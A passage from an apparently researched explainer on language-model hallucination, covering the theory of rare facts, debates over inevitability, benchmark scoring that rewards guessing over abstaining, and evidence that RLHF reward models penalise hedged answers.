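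Training a model on text in which many people admit ignorance need not make it output "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. For each question, Kalai and colleagues' calibrated model outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training source does, even if the answer never appeared in its training text. That frequency reflects how often the writers admitted not knowing, which can be unrelated to what the model has learned.

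Asking the same question several times can expose a guess. OpenAI's preprint "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports DeepSeek-V3's answers to three requests for Adam Kalai's birthday, each with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, while the real date is in autumn. Any one of these dates could pass for a fact, but together they look like guesses. Because DeepSeek-V3 is a finished assistant, its answers illustrate guessing but don't test the theorem.

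Some errors, however, do not look like scattered guesses. Mason and Anand found that models wrote invented citations with less hesitation than real ones, whereas a model guessing at an arbitrary fact should spread its probability widely. This is another reason to think that invented references have a different cause.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier Kalai and Vempala version of the theorem, which makes similar use of the share of facts that appear only once (singletons). They began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, trained on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of singletons from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As that share increased, the share of false records the models generated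 rose from about 0% to about 50%.

This evidence supports the direction of the prediction more than its size. When every record is a singleton, the bound in its simplest form sets the minimum error rate at 100% minus miscalibration, so the error rate can be 50% only if miscalibration is at least about 50 points. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate in these experiments, but the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models and datasets. Miao and Kearns therefore treated the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly.

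They then fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on invented biographies. The models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, are very old by current standards. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again made fewer false statements.

Miao and Kearns also made the models less calibrated on purpose by repeating training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training cut the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%. For GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, because higher miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees but does not require the actual rate to fall.

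The transformer experiments varied the fine-tuning data, whereas the theorem is mainly about pretraining. The two listed reviewers have the same initials and affiliations as Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, so the review was probably not independent.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that Kalai and Vempala's argument does not require the model to be calibrated. Under the argument's other assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly give some to false ones. If it spreads that probability over many new statements, most of them are false, because falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and if it puts it all on a single new statement, it has no way of selecting a true one.

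This limits when a model with a large δ can avoid errors. The model that only repeats the 800 birthdays avoids them because it never says anything new, and bad calibration alone would not have prevented them. Das and Srivastava also show that more training data cannot remove hallucination as long as the model still produces new statements at some rate.

Both results rely on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text might contain it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was correct.

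The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but not for facts that follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic for this reason and concede that a model might hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day. Much professional advice falls between the two. A drug's side effects can be partly predicted from those of similar drugs, but the date of a court ruling cannot. The singleton rate is therefore a better guide to errors about names, dates and citation details than to errors of judgement. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback about what is true could reduce false statements even while a model continues to produce new ones.

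### The dispute over "inevitable"

Several papers argue that language models can never be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, base their argument on the theory of computation. They assume every question has exactly one correct output, given by a "ground truth" function, and define hallucination as any failure to reproduce that function exactly.

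The proof lists all the models in a column and all the questions in a row. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as anything other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

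The proof defines the truth so that it disagrees with the models. It shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but not that a particular model must be wrong about birthdays or drug doses in this one. Xu and colleagues also name real tasks that exceed a model's computing time, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, though few people seeking advice need such a list. The list has 2ⁿ entries, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once n is large enough.

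The argument also gives no error rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. A model that fails only on questions longer than a million words fails on infinitely many, but hardly anyone would notice. They prove that a suitable training method with enough good data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even if the model still fails on infinitely many questions. However, developers may have far less data than this requires, and the rare-facts theorem is about that shortage.

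*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) surveys these arguments and adds one about the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program. A model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce an algorithm that solves the problem.

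This proof requires the model to answer yes or no every time. The survey treats a refusal as a different kind of failure, which it calls incompleteness. Mohsin and colleagues also assert that larger models "fail more confidently", but their hallucination theorems concern wrong outputs, not confidence. Their restatement of the infinite-failures proof also mistakenly assigns models to questions by the formula k mod (k + 1). This always equals k, so the proof establishes only one failure for each model. Xu and colleagues' version does not have this error.

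In its announcement of the rare-facts paper, OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The preprint describes a simple system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models with access to external knowledge such as databases. Kalai and Vempala warned from the start against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. The practical question is how many useful answers an assistant would have to withhold to avoid errors, which depends on how well it can identify its guesses.

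In the imaginary world, withholding every birthday with a probability below 50% would remove all of the model's errors and almost none of its correct answers. Real models have much weaker signals of which answers are wrong. On Hu and colleagues' questions, for instance, Llama-3.1 8B's uncertainty barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so a similar cut-off would have discarded many correct answers along with the errors.

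## Tests graded on accuracy: the four-model abstention experiment

Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so an assistant's scores usually fall when its developer makes it withhold guesses. Kalai and colleagues give this as the reason developers have not eliminated hallucination, although several methods reduce it.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A model that has no information about a person's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. OpenAI points out that over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher on accuracy than one that abstains.

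Kalai and colleagues prove this for any question graded 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. At least one possible response must be right, so the responses' chances of being right add up to at least 1. Since there are finitely many responses, at least one has a chance above zero. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer.

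A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from guessing, which is above zero only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

The table applies this threshold to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from guessing | Better choice |
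|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

A tester can create the same incentive by awarding t points for abstaining and zero for an error. With t at 0.75, the model scores 0.6 points on average if it guesses and 0.75 if it abstains.

Some school exams have long taken marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the model has no information about the size of the penalty. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers, so they don't set how confident a model should be before it answers.

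### What the popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without that option, and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software bugs, gives an admission of uncertainty the same score as a wrong fix.

The exception is WildBench, in which a second model marks replies to real users out of 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6 under the marking guide.

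The survey covers a small sample of tests. One of the four leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a collection of hundreds, some of which accept "I don't know" as the correct answer. The survey is good evidence about the scores that got the most attention in mid-2025, but some of that has since changed.

### The experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a simple method of reducing hallucination would look like an improvement under different scoring. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, one of which asks in what years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

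The method is a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it returns "I don't know". Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Rubric not stated, L = 0 | Rubric not stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
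|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, for all four models. It raises the score in every other column, and all the differences are statistically significant.

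With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The first two columns therefore also show how often each model was wrong and how often it abstained when nobody had stated a rubric:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
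| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For every 100 questions, the check removed 30 of GPT-5's errors and 7 of its right answers. That trade is worthwhile for anyone who thinks an error does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini, which lost 19 errors and 10 right answers, the threshold is about half. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would count the lost right answers but not the avoided errors.

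The check catches guesses that vary from one attempt to the next, like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. It misses errors that the model repeats, which is probably why the models still answered between 9% and 20% of the questions incorrectly. It also requires three calls to the model instead of one.

### What stating the rubric adds

At a penalty of 1, the check raises scores whether or not the question states the rubric, so the penalty alone is enough to make abstention worthwhile. Stating the rubric also helps, because the models change their answers in response. It raised Grok's score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did without a stated rubric. Claude had abstained on a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the stated rubric had no penalty for errors.

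The gains at a stated penalty of zero need a more cautious reading. Abstaining is pointless at that setting, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that has the model pick the better of its two answers. A developer could use the same prompt on an ordinary accuracy test, and it would probably raise the score there too. These results show that one system can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do, but they don't show that abstaining improves accuracy.

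At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. These are the thresholds above which the rubric made answering worthwhile. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

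This overconfidence shows in the models' behavior rather than in the numerical confidence they give when asked. It differs from inverted confidence because a model can have too low a threshold for answering and still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

Two models can have similar accuracy but very different error rates. In the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in September 2025, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini) answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini was slightly ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

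Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, with and without a statement that only right answers earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure.

| Model | Told to guess | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Once both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini came out ahead. Its earlier deficit had come from its caution and not from knowing less.

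GPT-5-mini also seems to have been abstaining on the questions it was likely to get wrong. Telling it to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess. So the model had a useful signal of which answers it lacked, but a single instruction was enough to make it answer anyway.

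### How AA-Omniscience defines a hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, provides more recent figures. It tests models on specialist facts in law, health, software and other fields. Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it states no penalty.

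Another model then grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. When the question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong. The test produces two main figures besides accuracy:

- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues report that Anthropic used a net score of this kind in its 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.6.
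- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Abstentions and partly right answers count in the divisor.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had 26%. But of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 56% of GPT-5's and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku made fewer errors because it attempted far fewer questions, not because its answers were more reliable.

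Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 test had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

Artificial Analysis measured similar accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro (56%) and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro (55%), but the hallucination rate fell sharply. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gave the earlier model's rate as 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a fall of 38 percentage points.

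In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version with 3,000 questions, after removing those that had become too easy. Its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions and given a partly right answer or none on the other 9%.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
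|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | about 50% | about 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded a 1% rate for MiniCPM5-1B, an even smaller model. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy beside it.

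The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 80%. Its 12 errors would then be out of 20 questions not fully right instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

Artificial Analysis includes both figures in its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model with accuracy A and hallucination rate H gains from replacing an abstention with a guess only if the guess has a chance above 1/(3 − 2A − H) of being right. For a model with an accuracy of 40% and a hallucination rate of 50%, that threshold is 59%. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is above 100%, so replacing an abstention with even a correct answer would very slightly lower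 its total.

Blind guessing on AA-Omniscience therefore no longer helps a model in this ranking, though it does help on most of the tests in the 2025 survey. But five of the other eight tests in the index, which together carry half of the total weight, still score each attempt as pass or fail.

### What abstention costs, and the hedged answer

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, object that abstaining discards too many useful answers. They simulated a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Although the model was well calibrated, reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Most of the published AUROCs they reviewed for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

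Real models have sometimes lost fewer right answers than the simulation suggests. The consistency check removed about two-thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which lost 14%, 14% and 27% of their right answers. The comparison is loose because the simulation removes a larger share of errors, and removing the last errors loses the most right answers. More strikingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 16 points fewer errors than its predecessor, with almost the same accuracy. It may also know more, in which case its new right answers would offset some of those it now withholds.

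Yona and colleagues propose a third option, giving the answer with a hedge. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the 60 right answers and warns the user that any of the 100 could be wrong. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states without such a warning.

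A hedge is informative only if it varies with the model's own uncertainty, which Yona and colleagues define by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They consider matching hedges to this uncertainty easier than knowing which answers are true, because it depends only on the model. But like the consistency check, it doesn't catch an error the model would repeat every time, so a model that hedged faithfully would state that wrong answer with full confidence.

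A scheme that grades responses as right, wrong or abstained has no category for hedged answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is deliberately simple. AA-Omniscience counts a question as not attempted only if the model gives no answer, so a wrong answer that begins with "probably" presumably counts as an ordinary error.

Accuracy grading can explain why a model answers when it doesn't know, but not why it sounds sure. If the grader looks only at the content, "10 September" and "probably 10 September" get the same mark, so the model gains nothing by leaving out "probably".

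### Do test scores shape the models people use?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely say how much harm a wrong answer would do them. That harm varies widely, and they point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. A model that does well under open rubrics can control its guessing when told the stakes, but someone asking about a drug dose will probably not state them and will get the model's default behavior. In the experiment, Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok answered at least 93% of the questions when nobody mentioned a penalty.

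Testers could instead hide the penalty and set it to suit the subject, which would measure whether a model can estimate the stakes without being told. Kalai and colleagues consider this possible but note that different harms are hard to quantify.

The argument is weakest in linking leaderboards to the finished model. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so accuracy tests favour models that guess. That is plausible, but their experiment shows only which scores would rise or fall if a developer adopted the consistency check, and they didn't observe a developer making that choice. OpenAI also concedes in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and they place much of the responsibility on tests that other organisations wrote.

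The history of the models gives mixed evidence on whether leaderboards influence developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, a more cautious model than o4-mini, even though it scored lower on SimpleQA accuracy. But *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini's hallucination rate fell sharply after Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its index. The timing is consistent with developers responding to what leaderboards measure, but Google could have had other reasons for the change.

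A direct test would develop two versions of the same pretrained model, selecting one by accuracy and the other by a score that penalises wrong answers. If the argument is right, the version selected by accuracy should guess more on questions not used in either selection. Kalai and colleagues report no such experiment. Scoring would affect behaviour more directly in training that rewards right answers, and researchers can study that effect without waiting for leaderboards to change.

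## Training on human ratings: reward models that prefer assured answers

Developers train AI assistants using people's comparisons of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These raters notice tone as well as content. If they prefer assured answers, the assistant may learn to drop words like "probably" and sound assured whether or not it is right. A test that marks only content would give it no reason to drop those words. Experiments show that reward models, which stand in for the raters during this training, give much lower scores to answers that express doubt. How much of that bias reaches the finished assistant is less certain.

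### From a rater's choice to an assistant's habits

The developer starts with a model that has already learned from example conversations. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single score instead of the next word. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

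−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the lead of one response over the other into a probability. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance that a rater would choose that response.

The assistant then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the assistant close to the model it started from. The best balance between score and penalty, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues set out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), is

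new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model.

A reward model can learn to favor assured answers because the raters favor them. It can also learn this from raters who care only about quality. If the better responses in the training pairs tend to express less doubt, the model can use an assured tone to predict which response the raters chose.

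The exponential in the formula then magnifies the reward model's preference. Suppose an assistant hedges half of its answers, and the reward model scores the unhedged version of each answer 1 point above the hedged one. With β at 0.5, the odds of an unhedged answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and only 12% of answers keep their hedge. With β at 0.1, about one in 22,000 answers keeps its hedge.

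This kind of bias makes hedges rarer but leaves them more common on wrong answers than on right ones. If the assistant initially hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, the same 1-point bonus, with β at 0.5, reduces these shares to 17% and 3%. The AUROC of hedging falls from 0.70 to 0.57, and 83% of the errors now have no warning. Sadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. For hedges to become more common on right answers in the example above, the bonus for assurance would have to be at least 0.9 points larger on wrong answers than on right ones.

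### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, investigated why models from 2023 used overconfident wording. They compared base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and raters' choices, and concluded that RLHF was a key contributor and that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. The models' wording was still somewhat related to their accuracy. When the researchers asked nine models to mark how certain they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged answers and the 25% expected from guessing.

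Raters seem to prefer plain statements to emphatic ones, though. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones such as "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative scores. Such scoring would favour an assistant that leaves out doubt without adding emphasis, which fits the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, which were mostly stated plainly.

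In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models score responses that include a numerical confidence rating. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set that labels one response in each pair as better, and added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They gave each response a random rating, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

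| Responses compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Better and worse, no confidence scores | The better response usually won |
| Better with low confidence, worse with high | The worse response won far more often |
| The better response with high and with low confidence | High confidence won consistently |
| The worse response with high and with low confidence | High confidence won consistently |

Every reward model they tested showed the bias, to varying degrees, though it was weaker when they attached the scores without the instruction. A response can count as worse in this test set because of its style or safety rather than because it is false. The result is also weak evidence about raters, because the data used to train reward models rarely contain confidence scores, so the models were extending what they had learned to an unfamiliar kind of text.

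*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is a newer replication that used ordinary hedges and answers that were clearly right or wrong. Five reward models scored answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. Four of the five were among the best available, and Skywork-Llama-8B led the main leaderboard for reward models. The first two columns of figures below are for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the last is an average over four question sets.

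| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly | Hedged right answer beats a plain wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% | 46% | 27 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% | 56% | 23 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% | 57% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% | 31% | 31 points |
| DeBERTa (older) | 38% | 46% | 9 points |

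A good reward model would score a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it, so the first column should be near 100%. But the three Skywork models nearly always scored the unhedged version higher. The only exception in the study was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on one of the other question sets.

The bias is about as common for right answers as for wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version higher for about 98% of wrong answers on MMLU and about 99% of right ones. These percentages measure how often the plain version scored higher, not by how much, but they give no sign of the extra reward for assured errors that an inversion would need. Fein and colleagues also let each reward model choose among the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. Its choice was either unrelated to whether it could identify the right answer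 or had a weak positive correlation with it, of at most 0.35.

Much of the bias is easy to remove. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and plain answers, and subtracted that component before computing the score. The accuracy loss caused by hedging fell from an average of 22.6 points to nearly zero, and general accuracy on a standard test of reward models did not change. They did not train an assistant with the corrected scores.

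### Whether training passes the bias on

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training. Leng and colleagues cite it among the studies that found overconfidence after RLHF, and suggest training may have sharpened the model's probabilities. The exponential formula shows how that can happen. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward model scores the first 1 point higher, then with β at 0.5 training raises the first answer's probability to 92%, although the model has learned nothing new about which is correct.

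Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training and found that the trained versions stated confidence near the top of the scale for more of their answers. In their results for Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO reduced calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, which covered six question sets, each with and without written reasoning. This contradicts their statement that PPO made calibration worse. For Mistral-7B, the changes were small and mixed.

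Both observations can be true, because accuracy rose more than confidence. When a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, this implies an average confidence of about 93% before PPO and 94% after, while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. So the model was already far too confident before a reward model influenced it.

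This experiment gave the bias little opportunity to act, since none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. In another run, Leng and colleagues added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the biased reward model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the same arithmetic gives these results:

| Llama3-8B on TruthfulQA | Accuracy | Average stated confidence (approximate) |
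|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41% | 87% |
| PPO, no confidence scores in training | 47% | 89% |
| PPO, confidence scores in training | 44% | 99% |

On an object-counting test, the model from the third run had an accuracy of 50.3%, a calibration error of 49.7 points and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. These figures are possible only if the model rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on practically every answer. A biased reward can therefore push stated confidence to the top of the scale for right and wrong answers alike.

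In a recent experiment, Lamparth and colleagues found that training with a reward model that heavily penalizes hedging did not by itself raise an assistant's stated confidence. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, repeating the run with four random seeds. Stated confidence rose only when they also penalized longer answers. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions then fell, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

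They interpret this as "reward bias substitution", in which penalising one feature that a reward model rewards makes training push harder on other features associated with a high score. The length penalty may also have contributed more directly, since hedges add words and the penalty discourages them. Under either explanation, confidence could have risen without the penalty but did not. A reward model's bias against expressed doubt is therefore not enough by itself to make an assistant more confident, at least in a small model that had already been through post-training. Developers who shorten their assistants' answers should check whether the answers also become more confident.

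The evidence doesn't support a general rule about how post-training affects calibration. In Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 comparison, for example, calibration improved. Post-training can raise both accuracy and confidence, and calibration depends on which rises more.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, neither of which requires anyone to mark answers as right or wrong. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair: the better and the worse response, each with a high and a low confidence score. The training reduces

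−[log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) + log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))]

so the reward model learns to score high confidence above low on good responses and below it on bad ones. Because the rater's choice stands in for correctness here, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in quality where the data recorded one.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward r for what remains, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards, a. The final reward is

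r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 2. A response worth 3 earns 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. A response worth 1 earns 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

One weakness of the formula is that it is linear in s, the stated confidence. The reward is highest at 100% if the response is expected to be slightly better than average, and at 0% if it is expected to be slightly worse. PPO-C penalises confident bad answers, but it never makes stating 60% the best choice, even when 60% is accurate.

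These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence scores, biased reward | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 0.58 |

Both corrections lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy. PPO-C cut calibration error by nearly three-quarters compared with ordinary PPO, and scores on two tests of general helpfulness fell only slightly. But AUROC did not improve, so although the corrected models expressed less confidence overall, their confidence would still have done little to help a user spot errors. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C lowered calibration error from 42.5 to 34.9 points, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.49.

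The same idea worked better with DPO. On grade-school maths problems with written reasoning, the corrected version of Mistral-7B had a calibration error of 19 points instead of 42 and an AUROC of 0.72 instead of 0.53. Leng and colleagues got about a third of each gain by training on the same pairs without confidence scores, so the rest probably came from the correction.

### How people respond to confident advice

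People who are not paid to compare chatbots share the raters' preference. In a UC Irvine study of trust in language models, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a language model's answers to exam questions and asked them to estimate the chance that each was right. The estimates were too high, and longer explanations raised them further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

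People trust an assistant that leaves out its doubts about as much as one that claims to be certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as those that began with "I'm certain". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

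In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) measured how misplaced confidence affects decisions. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right on exactly half of the puzzles. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. It was misleading on seven, with low confidence on right advice or high confidence on wrong advice, and medium on the other five.

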